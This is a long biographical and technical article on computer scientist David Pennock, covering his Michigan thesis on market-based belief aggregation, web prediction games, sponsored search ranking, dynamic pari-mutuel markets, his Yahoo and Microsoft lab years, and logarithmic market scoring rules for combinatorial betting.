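# David Pennock: career and research from Michigan to DIMACS

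## Physics at Duke and a Michigan doctorate on markets and belief, to 1999

David M. Pennock is an American computer scientist who designs markets and betting rules that combine many people's forecasts into one. He is a professor of computer science at Rutgers University and directs DIMACS, the Center for Discrete Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science, according to the university's *Pennock, David*. Before that he spent two decades in research laboratories at NEC, Overture, Yahoo and Microsoft.

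Pennock earned a bachelor's degree in physics, magna cum laude, and then a master's in computer science, both at Duke University, according to the speaker's biography for his talk *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation*. The only date found for the physics degree is 1993, from *David Pennock*, an entry on The Org, a website of company organisation charts.

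Pennock wrote his doctorate at the University of Michigan under Michael Wellman. Wellman had trained at MIT in reasoning and planning under uncertainty, and at Michigan he was building artificial economies in which programs trade to divide up resources. Pennock's thesis, *Aggregating Probabilistic Beliefs: Market Mechanisms and Graphical Representations* (1999), examines how a market price depends on traders' beliefs and whether a computer can store a group's combined belief as compactly as one person's. Pennock and Wellman worked on both questions in four papers for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in 1996, 1997, 1999 and 2000, the last after Pennock had left for NEC.

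### Securities, pools and networks

In this work, a security is a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who doesn't mind risk and thinks there is a 70% chance of rain will buy the rain security for less than 70 cents and sell it for more. People therefore read a price of 60 cents as a market probability of 60%.

Belief aggregation means combining several people's probabilities for an event into one, and an opinion pool is a formula for doing it. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool, for a yes/no event, is a weighted average of the log-odds, where the odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. An advantage of the linear pool is that you can lump several outcomes together before or after averaging and get the same result. The logarithmic pool has the advantage that updating on a new fact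 gives the same result before or after the probabilities are combined. The statistician Christian Genest proved in 1984 that no pool has both properties, unless it always matches one person's probabilities or fails to preserve unanimous opinions.

A proper scoring rule rewards a single forecaster after the event, using a formula that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports their true probability. One such rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone, raising the price as people buy. Both are very important in Pennock's later work, but the market in his thesis uses neither. Its traders deal only with each other, so it needs no subsidy, and they have an incentive to be honest because their own money is at stake.

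The remaining tool is the Bayesian network. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes/no events has over a million entries, one for each combination of outcomes. A Bayesian network replaces the table with a graph in which each event is a node, with arrows running into it from the events it directly depends on (its parents). The computer stores only each event's probabilities given its parents, which takes far fewer numbers than the full table if most events have few parents.

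### An economy that computes probabilities

The first paper, Pennock and Wellman's *Toward a Market Model for Bayesian Inference* (1996), shows how to turn any such network of yes/no events into an economy, which they named MarketBayes. The goods are securities on combinations of events. If B has probability 0.2 in the network when A happens, the security on "A and B" should cost a fifth as much as the security on A. Pennock and Wellman add a simulated consumer who values the two in that ratio and trades whenever their prices depart from it. Simulated producers enforce the laws of probability. A producer can convert one unit of A into one unit of "A and B" plus one of "A and not B", or back again. It profits from any gap between the price of A and the sum of the other two prices, and its trades push the prices back into line.

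They proved that the network's probabilities are equilibrium prices in this economy, meaning prices at which supply meets demand. They also proved that this equilibrium is the only one, provided an arrow links every two parents of the same event. They tested a network of four events, which became an economy with 21 goods, 18 consumers and two producers. Wellman's market software brought the prices to within 0.001 of the correct probabilities. They had no general proof that bidding always reaches equilibrium, and they described the main contribution as "an existence argument".

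This was only groundwork for belief aggregation. Each conditional probability in the test economy belonged to a single consumer, so the consumers had no disagreements. They also had built-in preferences for securities, whereas a real trader's preferences come from beliefs and a desire for money.

### How attitudes to risk set the price

Pennock and Wellman's *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (1997) starts with a trader who believes that an event has probability P and sees a security on it priced at p. A trader who buys x securities gains (1 − p)x dollars if the event happens and loses px dollars if it doesn't. The trader is risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, and so buys when P is above p and sells when P is below p. The amount depends on the exact shape of the trader's utility function,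 which converts dollars into satisfaction.

Take exponential utility first, −e^(−cy) for a gain of y dollars. The number c measures aversion to risk, and 1/c is the trader's risk tolerance. People with this utility accept or refuse a given gamble regardless of how rich they are. Maximising expected utility gives the purchase

x = (1/c) × (log-odds of P − log-odds of p).

In equilibrium every security bought is a security sold, so the purchases of all traders add up to zero. Adding the formula over the traders and solving for the price gives

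log-odds of p = average of the traders' log-odds, weighted by risk tolerance.

This is the logarithmic opinion pool, a formula that statisticians had been using for other reasons.

Logarithmic utility, where satisfaction is the logarithm of total wealth, leads somewhere else. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), which Pennock wrote much later with Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford, has a compact derivation, a simplified version of an older result by the finance scholar Mark Rubinstein. A trader with wealth w now buys

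x = w × (P − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The divisor p(1 − p) is the same for every trader, so it cancels when the purchases add up to zero. The price then equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth, which is the linear pool.

Two traders are enough to see the difference. One believes 0.8 and the other 0.5.

Suppose two traders with exponential utility and equal risk tolerance put the odds of an event at 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. Averaging their log-odds gives the geometric mean of the odds, 2 to 1, so the price is 2/3. If each has a risk tolerance of $100, the optimist wants to buy 100 × ln(4/2), about 69 securities, and the other wants to sell 100 × ln(2/1), the same number.

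If each trader has logarithmic utility and $100, the price is (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. The optimist buys 100 × 0.15/(0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 66 securities, and the other trader again wants to sell exactly that many.

The same pair of beliefs happens to appear in the 1999 paper, Pennock and Wellman's *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, and the numbers agree. Two people there give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the logarithmic pool with equal weights yields 0.367 + 0.300, or 2/3. The linear pool yields 0.365 + 0.285, or 0.65. (A reader who checks will find 0.41 printed in place of 0.285. It is a slip, since the entry is the average of 0.25 and 0.32.)

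Here the two pools give nearly the same result, but they differ much more when somebody is nearly certain. If the 0.8 is changed to 0.99, the linear pool gives 0.745 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.91. This happens because a completely certain trader with logarithmic utility spends everything on the security, so wealth caps that person's influence. A completely certain trader with exponential utility would buy without limit, and no finite group of doubters could keep the price down.

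Opinion pools were already known, and the market derivation mainly gave meaning to their weights. Anyone who uses an opinion pool has to decide how much each expert counts, and the statistician Simon French had objected in 1985 that nobody had defined these weights in terms of anything observable. In the market, they are shares of risk tolerance or of wealth. This definition gives the weights a meaning but is less help in deciding how much each expert should count, because a person willing to lose more money does not necessarily know more. Pennock and Wellman suggest reading low risk aversion as a kind of confidence in one's beliefs, which is a fair description of behaviour but leaves open whether the confidence is justified.

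They also proved that a group of traders with exponential utility trades like a single "super-agent" whose belief is the equilibrium price and whose risk tolerance is the sum of the members' tolerances. The two traders above together trade like one who assigns a probability of 2/3 and has a risk tolerance of $200. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale had analysed racetrack betting, where winners share the pot, as a way to find a consensus probability. With two bettors and equal budgets, the one who spread their probabilities more evenly alone determined the result. Pennock and Wellman attributed this flaw to the arbitrary budgets and let risk aversion limit the bets instead.

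Other researchers have since extended the link between risk and pooling. *Machine Learning Markets* (2011) shows that changing the traders' utility functions reproduces various standard methods for combining statistical models, and *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents* (2015) applies the idea to automated market makers.

### Can a group keep the structure its members share?

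In 1999, Pennock and Wellman proved that when several experts agree on the structure of a Bayesian network but disagree about the probabilities, their combined belief does not in general fit that structure. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that it would.

Their first example is the pair of experts just mentioned, who both consider two events independent. The first expert gives each event a probability of 0.5, and the second gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The linear pool gives the events probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55, so if they were still independent, both would happen with probability 0.3575. The pooled probability of both happening is instead 0.365, so averaging has created a dependence that neither expert believes in.

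The logarithmic pool passes this test but fails when there are three events. If the experts agree that two independent events both influence a third, the first two will generally be dependent in the pooled belief.

The theorem shows that no pool can preserve all agreed independencies between events while also meeting three mild conditions: it respects unanimous opinions, it doesn't just copy one member, and the relative probability it gives to two outcomes depends only on what the members think of those two outcomes. In the proof, preserving independence and meeting the last condition together force the pool to be a weighted average plus a constant. Respecting unanimity removes the constant, which leaves the weighted average that was already shown to fail.

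Averaging the network's tables one at a time doesn't help either. Pennock and Wellman give two experts fixed beliefs about two events and average the table entries. The chance of both events happening comes out at 0.3 when the arrow is drawn from the first event to the second, but 0.333 when the arrow is reversed and the beliefs are unchanged.

The logarithmic pool does preserve what they call Markov independencies. In these cases, once you know the outcomes of an event's immediate neighbours in the graph, the other events give no further information about it. The independence in the three-event example is not of this kind, because two independent causes become informative about each other once you know their common effect. This result makes it possible to combine the experts' networks by linking all parents that share a child, dropping the directions of the arrows, merging the graphs, and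 converting the result back into a Bayesian network. The merged graph may be much larger than any of the originals, but it can still be far smaller than the full table.

### When a few securities are enough

People also use securities to reduce their risk, as when a farmer buys one that pays out in a drought. Economists had long known that a "complete" market allocates risk so well that no further trade could help one person without hurting another. But a complete market for M yes/no events needs 2^M − 1 securities, or 1,048,575 for 20 events. In *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (2000), Pennock and Wellman ask whether a Bayesian network can reduce that number.

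Their design has one security for each probability stored in the network. Most of these securities are conditional. A security on B given A pays like an ordinary one if A happens, and the buyer gets a refund if A doesn't. A chain of 20 events, each depending only on the one before, needs 39 securities.

Whether 39 is enough depends on more than the traders' beliefs. A homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the chance of a fire alone would justify, because a dollar is worth more after the house has burnt down. The homeowner's bets therefore reveal only belief multiplied by the value of an extra dollar. Economists call these products, rescaled to add up to one, risk-neutral probabilities. Pennock and Wellman proved that the small market does as well as a complete one if, in equilibrium, every trader's risk-neutral probabilities have the independencies shown in the graph.

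That condition is awkward because trading moves money between outcomes, which changes the probabilities in question. Exponential utility removes this difficulty because the effects of separate bets multiply and then cancel. The small market is enough if all traders have exponential utility and agree on the Markov independencies, the graph links all parents that share a child, and the traders' existing stakes divide up according to the graph's structure. With logarithmic utility, the same agreement may not be enough. *Graphical Models for Groups* (2005), the later journal article on this work, states that "most of our results are negative".

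### Traders who learn from prices

Deriving the pools requires further assumptions, which Pennock and Wellman set out in 1997. One is that traders ignore their own effect on the price. This is reasonable when there are many traders but hard to justify with two, because each would gain by trading less. The more important assumption is that traders don't change their beliefs when they see the price.

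Suppose two traders both start at even odds, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 0.8, or 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces would be at 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Either pool gives 0.8, since the traders agree, and at that price neither wants to trade. The model averages their opinions but can't combine the evidence behind them. The 1999 paper describes a pool that can, in which a single decision-maker treats every expert's opinion as data, but that person must specify how all the opinions are related.

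Real traders do watch prices. In the paper that introduced market scoring rules, the economist Robin Hanson recalls a standard result that people who start from a common prior and keep announcing their beliefs must end up with common estimates. Pennock and Wellman remark in a footnote that one can apply their formulas to the beliefs traders hold after learning from the price. The mathematics then still holds, but the formula takes as input the beliefs that the market was supposed to produce. A few years later, Pennock took up the process this leaves out as a coauthor of *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2002), which studies how a market computes on its way to equilibrium.

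## NEC, Overture and the first years at Yahoo, 1999 to 2005

Pennock went from Michigan to the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, New Jersey, a laboratory of the Japanese electronics company. At NEC he worked with Steve Lawrence and C. Lee Giles on data from the web. In 2001 he was also an adjunct professor at Pennsylvania State University, according to PeerJ's *David M Pennock*. By March 2003, when CNN/Money (2003) asked him about prediction markets, he had moved to Overture Services, a company in Pasadena, California, that sold advertising beside search results. Yahoo bought Overture later that year, and by July 2004 Pennock was a senior research scientist at Yahoo Research Labs, still in Pasadena.

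### Forecasts from web games

Pennock's thesis dealt with a mathematical market, but at NEC he could study real traders, because thousands of people were already trading on the web for fun. On the Hollywood Stock Exchange they used play money to buy "MovieStocks", whose value depended on a film's first four weeks at the American box office. On the Foresight Exchange they bet on questions such as when there would be a cure for AIDS.

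Pennock, Lawrence, Giles and Finn Årup Nielsen analysed both games in an NEC technical report, *The Power of Play* (2000), and published a short version as a letter in *Science* in February 2001. A conference paper the same year, *Extracting collective probabilistic forecasts from Web games*, also covered a contest on Formula One races.

Pennock's main result for films was a 94% correlation between a film's price and its earnings, which he gave to Saunders (2001) for the *Discover* article *Shares of Julia Roberts, Closing Up Nine Points*. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show whether the prices were at the right level, because it would have been the same if every price had been 20% too high.

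The Foresight Exchange allows a stricter test, because its prices are probabilities. According to Discover, claims priced at 20 cents came true about 20% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents about 80% of the time. On the Hollywood exchange, the highest-priced nominees won six of the eight main Oscars in 2001.

Pennock's explanation was that the games attract well-informed people who want to show off what they know. He didn't think games could replace real markets for most purposes. But in a news release carried by ScienceBlog (2001), he argued that the games could be "similarly valuable" for combining information and making predictions, and were easier to set up because they avoided the legal obstacles.

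### Play money against real money

Many economists expected play-money markets to forecast less accurately than real-money markets, since players had no money at risk. In 2003 Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money exchange called NewsFutures, challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to a bet on a *Washington Post* forum, staking French wine against Californian. The two men worked with Pennock and Brian Galebach, who ran forecasting contests, to compare the two kinds of market, and they published the results as *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004).

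They saw arguments for both real-money and play-money markets. People with money at stake have more reason to look for information. But a real-money market gives the most influence to the people who bet the most, and they may have inherited their wealth. In a play-money market, traders get rich by predicting well, so their influence depends more on skill.

The test covered 208 American football games between September and December 2003. For each game, the researchers recorded the last price before noon on NewsFutures and on TradeSports, a real-money exchange in Ireland. About 100 people traded on a typical game on NewsFutures, while bets on TradeSports averaged $7,530 per contract. The researchers also entered both exchanges in Galebach's contest, against 1,947 people. The contest used a proper scoring rule that awarded 100 − 400p² points per game, where p is the probability given to the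 team that lost. A 90% forecast earned 96 points if right and lost 224 if wrong.

The two exchanges scored almost the same, with TradeSports averaging 12.41 points a game and NewsFutures 12.43. The favourites on TradeSports had an average price of 65.1 out of 100, and 135 of the 208 won, or 64.9% (the paper mistakenly gives 65.9%). On NewsFutures the average price was 65.6 and 66.8% won. After 14 weeks NewsFutures was 11th in the contest and TradeSports 12th, and they finished the full season 6th and 8th. The average of all the contestants' forecasts, a linear opinion pool with equal weights, ranked 39th.

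With 208 games, the statistical test could have missed a small real difference, but it did detect the gap of about three points per game between NewsFutures and the contestants' average, with 99% confidence.

The choice of football is a bigger limitation. Reporters cover every team and bookmakers publish odds, so NewsFutures players could use information that real-money betting had already revealed. Prices on the two exchanges differed by 3.4 points on average, which Servan-Schreiber and colleagues took as a sign that both sets of prices weren't just copied from the bookmakers, but players could still have started from the odds and adjusted them. NewsFutures also held monthly auctions in which its richest players could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, so there were some real rewards.

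Evidence from other subjects is mixed. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, compared real-money and play-money forecasts for 19 films and found no significant difference. They contrast this with earlier research in which real money did better outside team sports.

Servan-Schreiber returned to the football study in a July 2026 Bloomberg Opinion article, *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*. He was answering defenders of Kalshi and Polymarket, two large real-money exchanges, who argue that prediction markets work only because traders have money at stake. He recalled winning the wine and concluded that money "did not matter at all."

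The study is good evidence against the word "only", but it doesn't support the broader conclusion, because it can't show how well play money would do on a subject where nobody is betting real money. The 2004 paper more carefully limited its conclusion to "this case". Servan-Schreiber adds that Hypermind, his later play-money exchange, beat two real-money exchanges on four political results in 2016 and 2017, including Brexit and Donald Trump's election. He describes all four as shocks, and an exchange that simply gave outsiders higher probabilities would also do well on such results.

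### Recommendations and reviews

Pennock also did work on web data that had little to do with markets. In 2002 he published *Methods and metrics for cold-start recommendations* with Andrew Schein, Alexandrin Popescul and Lyle Ungar. A recommendation system can suggest films by finding people whose ratings resemble yours, but this fails for a new film that nobody has rated. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. SIGIR, the computer science society for search research, gave the paper an honourable mention in 2014, the first year of its test of time award.

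*Mining the Peanut Gallery* (2003), written with Kushal Dave and Lawrence, described a tool that took the search results for a product, listed the attributes that reviewers discussed, and summarised opinion on each as poor, mixed or good. The tool used a classifier to sort text into positive and negative. The classifier picked out features of the text and scored them with techniques from information retrieval, the field behind search engines.

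The best versions matched or outperformed standard machine learning methods, though the results depended on the test. The paper made a more modest claim for the complete tool, that it could be "qualitatively useful". IW3C2 (2020), the committee behind the Web Conference, gave the paper its Seoul Test of Time Award in April 2020, when it had more than 2,640 citations. The committee's chair, Wendy Hall, called it the first paper to show that the approach was viable.

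### Which advertisement goes on top?

Overture had pioneered sponsored search, in which ad space beside search results is sold by auction. Advertisers paid only when somebody clicked, an average of about 40 cents per click in 2003. In the early 2000s Pennock began working with Juan Feng and Hemant Bhargava on how a search engine should rank the ads. Their paper, *Implementing Sponsored Search in Web Search Engines*, was published in 2007, and they look back on it in Smith (2020), *Note from the Editor*.

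After its editors screened the ads, Overture put the highest bidder's ad on top. Google ranked ads by the bid multiplied by the estimated probability of a click. Suppose one advertiser bids $1.00 and 2% of viewers click, while another bids $0.50 and 6% click. If advertisers pay what they bid, the first ad earns $2 per 100 views and the second earns $3. Overture would put the first ad on top, while Google would put the second there.

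Users are also less likely to notice ads in lower positions. Feng, Bhargava and Pennock modelled the chance of a click as the ad's relevance multiplied by a factor for its position, an assumption that later became standard. If an ad gets half as many clicks in second position as in first, the two ads together earn $3.50 per 100 views in Overture's order ($2.00 + $1.50) and $4.00 in Google's ($3.00 + $1.00).

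The advantage isn't always this large. In their simulations, it depended heavily on the correlation between bids and relevance. If the advertisers whom users most want to see also bid the most, the two rules produce much the same order, and ranking by bid avoids having to estimate click rates. They thought a positive correlation was the most natural case. Their model left out budgets, click fraud and strategic bidding. Calculating revenue from fixed bids may overstate it, because an advertiser who can keep the top place with a lower bid has good reason to lower it.

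Google's rule is also hard to apply to new advertisers, who have no click history. The search engine can learn about a new ad quickly by showing it at the top, but loses revenue and annoys users if the ad is irrelevant. A short trial isn't enough, because an ad that 2% of viewers click has a 36% chance of getting no clicks in its first 50 showings. Deciding how often to show new ads is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between trying unfamiliar slot machines and playing the best one found so far. The paper compared several ways to run such trials, including one that adjusts the number of showings as results come in.

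In 2020 the *INFORMS Journal on Computing* gave the paper its test of time award for 2003 to 2007. The award committee described it as one of the earliest studies of how search engines allocate ads.

### A racetrack pool with moving prices

A prediction market that matches buyers with sellers doesn't work well when few people are trading, because there is often nobody to take the other side of a trade. A market maker who trades with everyone solves this but can lose a lot of money.

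Racetracks avoid both difficulties by pooling the bets. If people bet $800 on horse A and $200 on horse B and A wins, each dollar on A gets back $1.25. Anyone can bet at any time, and the track only passes money from losers to winners. However, a dollar bet early earns the same as a dollar bet at the last minute, so bettors do best to wait for more information, and the odds before betting closes are a poor guide to what people know.

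In May 2004 Pennock presented a combination of the two, the dynamic pari-mutuel market. People buy shares in an outcome, and the winning shares split the pot equally. The price of a share rises as people buy it, which rewards those who act on information early. He derived several possible price rules. A later one appears in Chen, Pennock and Kasturi, *An Empirical Study of Dynamic Pari-mutuel Markets*. In its simplest form, with a shares sold in A and b in B, it is

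pot = √(a² + b²), price of A = a/pot, price of B = b/pot.

With 300 shares in A and 400 in B, the pot is $500 and the prices are $0.60 and $0.80. They add up to more than a dollar because a winning share doesn't pay exactly a dollar. If the market closed now, each A share would pay 500/300, or $1.67, if A won, and each B share would pay $1.25 if B won. A buyer of A breaks even on average if A's probability of winning is 0.60/1.67 = 0.36. The same calculation for B gives 0.64, and these are the market's implied probabilities.

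Now suppose someone buys 100 more shares in A. The pot has to rise to √(400² + 400²) = $565.69, so the buyer pays $65.69. The implied probability of A is now 50%, and the next buyer pays about 71 cents a share. If trading stops there and A wins, the 100 shares pay $141.42.

If other people then buy another 400 shares in A, those 100 shares pay only $111.80. Traders therefore have to predict how others will bet as well as who will win. To read probabilities from the prices, Pennock had to assume that the current payout is the best estimate of the final payout if that outcome wins. He couldn't prove this and called it the "most important question mark in my mind". The assumption may not hold, because if A is going to win, later news will tend to favour A, people will buy more of it, and the payout will fall.

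The square-root rule fixes two weaknesses of the 2004 designs. In those designs, the market maker only sold shares, so people who wanted to get out had to find a buyer or bet on the other side. In one version, somebody who bought at a peak could pick the winner and still lose money. Under the square-root rule, the market maker also buys shares back, and a bet on the winner can't lose money because shares never cost more than $1 and winning shares pay at least that much. The organiser has to put in a small sum to start the market and can lose no more than that.

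### The Tech Buzz Game

On 15 March 2005, Yahoo and O'Reilly Media launched the Tech Buzz Game, a public test in which players used play money to bet on which technologies people would search for. NewsFutures supplied the software. Gary Flake, the director of Yahoo Research Labs, presented the game and told Silicon Valley Watcher, "If this doesn't revolutionize auctions it will revolutionize gambling." Hicks (2005), in *Yahoo Project Builds Market Around Search Popularity*, credits the mechanism to Flake and Pennock, but Pennock was the sole author of the 2004 paper, in which he thanks Flake. Yahoo had applied for a patent in February 2004, and the patent office granted it as *Dynamic pari-mutuel market* (2010).

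The first phase had 47 markets, each with two to 12 rival technologies. A technology's "buzz score" was its share of the Yahoo searches in its market over the past seven days. Unlike at a racetrack, the money was split among the shareholders of every technology in proportion to its score. If Xbox, Nintendo and PlayStation scored 30, 50 and 20, their shareholders received 30%, 50% and 20% of the money.

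The game first used one of the rules from the 2004 paper, which kept the ratio between two prices equal to the ratio of the money invested. This rule allowed arbitrage, or trades with a guaranteed profit. Players discovered this in the second week, and in some markets every price fell quickly towards zero. Yahoo paused the contest and reopened it on 1 April with the square-root rule. Under that rule, the cost of a trade depends only on the number of shares before and after it, so a player who buys and sells until the totals return to where they started breaks even.

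Two accounts can still pass money between them. In the earlier market with 300 and 400 shares, account one buys 100 shares in A for $65.69, and account two buys another 100 for $74.63. Account one then sells its shares for $74.63 and account two sells for $65.69, which moves $8.94 from the second account to the first. This was tempting because each new account came with $10,000 and only the top three players won prizes. The rules banned multiple accounts, but Chen and colleagues found a small number of players trying it.

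Just before the first phase of the game closed in July 2005, the market's estimate was within 10 points of the actual buzz score for 162 of 305 stocks and off by 50 points or more for 21. This accuracy isn't impressive, since players could see the current search figures.

Price movements provide better evidence. Stocks that were cheap after the first week relative to their eventual payout tended to rise over the following weeks, and expensive ones tended to fall. In the second phase, when the market's estimate for a technology was above its current score, the score tended to rise. Some of this could happen without foresight, because a score that is unusually low one week will often recover by itself. The 4,819 human players made an average profit of $1,853, while 100 robots that traded at random lost an average of $11,615. Beating random trading shows only that people weren't completely baffled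 by the unfamiliar prices.

In 2005 MIT Technology Review included Pennock in its list of 35 innovators under 35. Its profile describes the new market as "part horse racing, part futures market" and his research as underlying sponsored search at Yahoo and Google. The claim about sponsored search is generous, because his paper with Feng and Bhargava compared ranking methods that Overture and Google were already using.

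## Yahoo and Microsoft research labs in New York, 2006 to 2019

Yahoo opened a research centre in New York in about October 2005. Its first subjects were to be media, microeconomics and e-commerce, according to *Yahoo hires DARPA director to head research* (Mills, 2005). Pennock moved there from Pasadena, but it is unclear when. The earliest dated evidence of him there is from March 2010, when Daniel Goldstein, the editor of Decision Science News, wrote in *Predict a lot (and that's an understatement)* that Pennock sat behind him at Yahoo Research. Goldstein had worked for Yahoo in New York since 2009, according to his own page, *Daniel Gray Goldstein*.

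Pennock led a group within the lab, not the lab itself. The lab's first head was the artificial intelligence researcher Ron Brachman, according to *Yahoo Snags DARPA AI Guru for NYC Research*. The biography for Pennock's November 2010 talk, *Implementing a 9.2 Quintillion Outcome Prediction Market*, describes him as running "a group focused on algorithmic economics", a field that combines computer science with the design of markets and auctions.

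In October 2006 he also started Oddhead, a blog that his colleague John Langford described as covering "information markets and other research topics" (*David Pennock starts Oddhead*, 2006).

### From Yahoo to Microsoft

In April 2012 Yahoo announced that it would cut 2,000 jobs, some of them in research. On 3 May Microsoft opened a New York lab that was "essentially a transplanted team from Yahoo", according to a New York Times story reproduced in MacSurfer's *Microsoft Taps Yahoo Scientists for New York Research Lab*. Jennifer Chayes, who already ran Microsoft's lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, became managing director of both. In *Start Spreading the News … Announcing Microsoft Research New York City!*, she counted 15 founding researchers, most of them from Yahoo. Microsoft hired 14 people from Yahoo according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft Hires 14 Yahoo Researchers to Kick-Start New NYC Research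 Lab*, but 13 according to Computational Complexity's *Microsoft Saves Yahoo NY Researchers* (2012).

The founders included the economist David Rothschild and the computer scientists Sébastien Lahaie and Miroslav Dudík, who all worked with Pennock on prediction markets. Langford and the sociologist Duncan Watts came too. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who works on machine learning and economics, joined that autumn.

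As assistant managing director, Pennock oversaw the lab's daily operations. Knies reports in *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab* that Pennock planned early on to start research, bring in academic visitors and get to know Microsoft's product groups, from Bing to Xbox. He expected to run the lab by consensus with Watts, Langford and the heads of the Cambridge lab. The team began in a Microsoft sales office and moved into its own space in August 2013.

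Pennock's Rutgers RAD Collaboratory biography says he "led" the lab for six years, which leaves out Chayes. Goldstein took over as assistant managing director in 2018, so the six years probably ran from 2012 to 2018. Pennock stayed at Microsoft until December 2019, according to The Org, and then moved to Rutgers.

He had also chaired the electronic commerce group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. The Rutgers biography calls him co-founder and co-editor of "the main journal in his field" but does not name it. The journal is *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation*. Vincent Conitzer and Preston McAfee were its editors when it began in 2013, so Pennock became co-editor later.

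### Matching bets on combinations

Most of Pennock's research on prediction markets in these years concerned bets on combinations of events. Bookmakers usually handle each bet separately, even when bets are logically related. If people bet heavily on Duke to win a basketball tournament, the odds on Duke's first game don't move, though Duke can't win the tournament without winning that game. A combinatorial prediction market lets people bet on combinations and keeps the prices of related bets consistent.

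Pennock began this work with Lance Fortnow, Joe Kilian and Michael Wellman before the move to New York. Their 2003 paper, *Betting Boolean-Style*, describes a market where traders can bet on any logical formula, such as "A and not B". An auctioneer collects the orders and looks for a set it can accept without risk.

Suppose one trader offers 40 cents for a security on "A and B". Another offers 30 cents for "A and not B", and a third offers 35 cents for "not A". No two of these orders match, but exactly one of the three securities will pay out. The auctioneer can accept all three, collect $1.05, pay $1 and keep five cents.

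Finding such sets is difficult when there are many events, because the auctioneer has to be safe from loss in every outcome, and each additional yes/no event doubles the number of outcomes. Fortnow and his coauthors proved that the problem is co-NP-complete if the auctioneer can fill part of an order. A method that solved it quickly in every case would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The problem is even harder if each order must be filled completely or not at all.

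Limiting what people can bet on sometimes makes orders easier to match. In 2007 Pennock, Yiling Chen, Fortnow and Evdokia Nikolova studied bets on the order in which horses finish a race. The auctioneer can match divisible orders quickly if traders bet on which positions a horse will take, but the problem is again hard if they bet that one horse will beat another. In the talk *Combinatorial Betting*, Pennock described the general aim as finding "reasonable restrictions" that still allow fast matching.

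Even a fast auctioneer can only fill orders that match each other. When people can choose among millions of bets, few will choose the ones that complete a match.

### A market maker that can lose only so much

Robin Hanson's automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule or LMSR, removes the need for a match. Let q₁ to qₙ be the numbers of securities it has sold on each of n possible outcomes. Its prices come from the cost function

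C(q) = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b).

A trader whose purchase changes the totals from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to $1. The organiser chooses b, and each trade moves prices less when b is larger.

In a market on a yes/no event with b = $100, both prices start at 50 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a probability of 0.8 buys "yes" until the price reaches 80 cents, which takes about 139 securities and costs $91.63. If the event happens, the trader profits by $47, or 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), which is the improvement in the logarithmic score when a forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.8.

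Each trader is therefore paid for improving on the previous forecast. As Midas Oracle's *Market Makers for Multi-Outcome Markets* explains, the market maker in effect pays only the last trader, because the intermediate payments cancel out.

The market maker can't lose more than b ln n, which is $69.31 in this example. Before anyone trades, C is b ln n, so the market maker collects C(q) − b ln n from traders. If outcome i happens, it pays out qᵢ, which is never more than C(q).

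The maximum loss grows slowly enough to make markets with enormous numbers of outcomes affordable. An American college basketball tournament with 63 games has 2^63 possible results, about 9.2 quintillion, but the maximum loss is b × 63 × ln 2, or about 43.7b. Running 63 separate yes/no markets with the same b would risk the same amount.

The LMSR is guaranteed to reward honesty only from traders who ignore their later trades. In *Computational Aspects of Prediction Markets*, Pennock, Chen and colleagues had set the goal of a forecast as good as one from an "omniscient center" with everybody's evidence. Chen, Daniel Reeves, Hanson, Pennock and others studied whether traders would reveal that evidence. If each trader has a separate noisy reading of the same fact, trading honestly at the first opportunity is an equilibrium. If the traders instead hold independent pieces of information that together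 determine the outcome, a trader may do better by waiting, or by bluffing and then correcting the price at a profit.

### Pricing a tournament

The remaining obstacle was computation. To price a bet exactly, the market maker sums exp(q/b) over the outcomes in which the bet wins and divides by the sum over all outcomes. A computer processing a billion outcomes a second would take 292 years to get through 2^63 of them.

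Shortcuts can't remove this difficulty in general. In 2008 Chen, Fortnow, Nicolas Lambert, Pennock and Vaughan proved that LMSR pricing is #P-hard even if every bet involves only two events. Suppose traders bet heavily on a series of statements such as "A or not B". The outcomes that make all the statements true then have nearly all the probability, and anyone who could calculate exact prices could use them to count those outcomes. Counting them is a #P-hard problem, and a method that was fast in every case would also settle P versus NP.

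The same year, Chen, Sharad Goel and Pennock proved in *Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments* that pricing arbitrary bets on a knockout tournament is #P-hard, but easy if people bet only on statements of the form "this team wins this game" and a few related ones.

Buying "Duke wins game 5" multiplies the weight of every bracket in which Duke wins game 5 by the same factor, so a bracket's weight is a product with one factor for each game. The computer can start with the first round and work upwards. For each team in each game, it multiplies three numbers: the team's factor for that game, the total weight of the ways the team could have reached that game, and the total weight of the ways any opponent could have reached it. A 64-team tournament has only 384 possible combinations of team and game, so this takes a fraction of a second.

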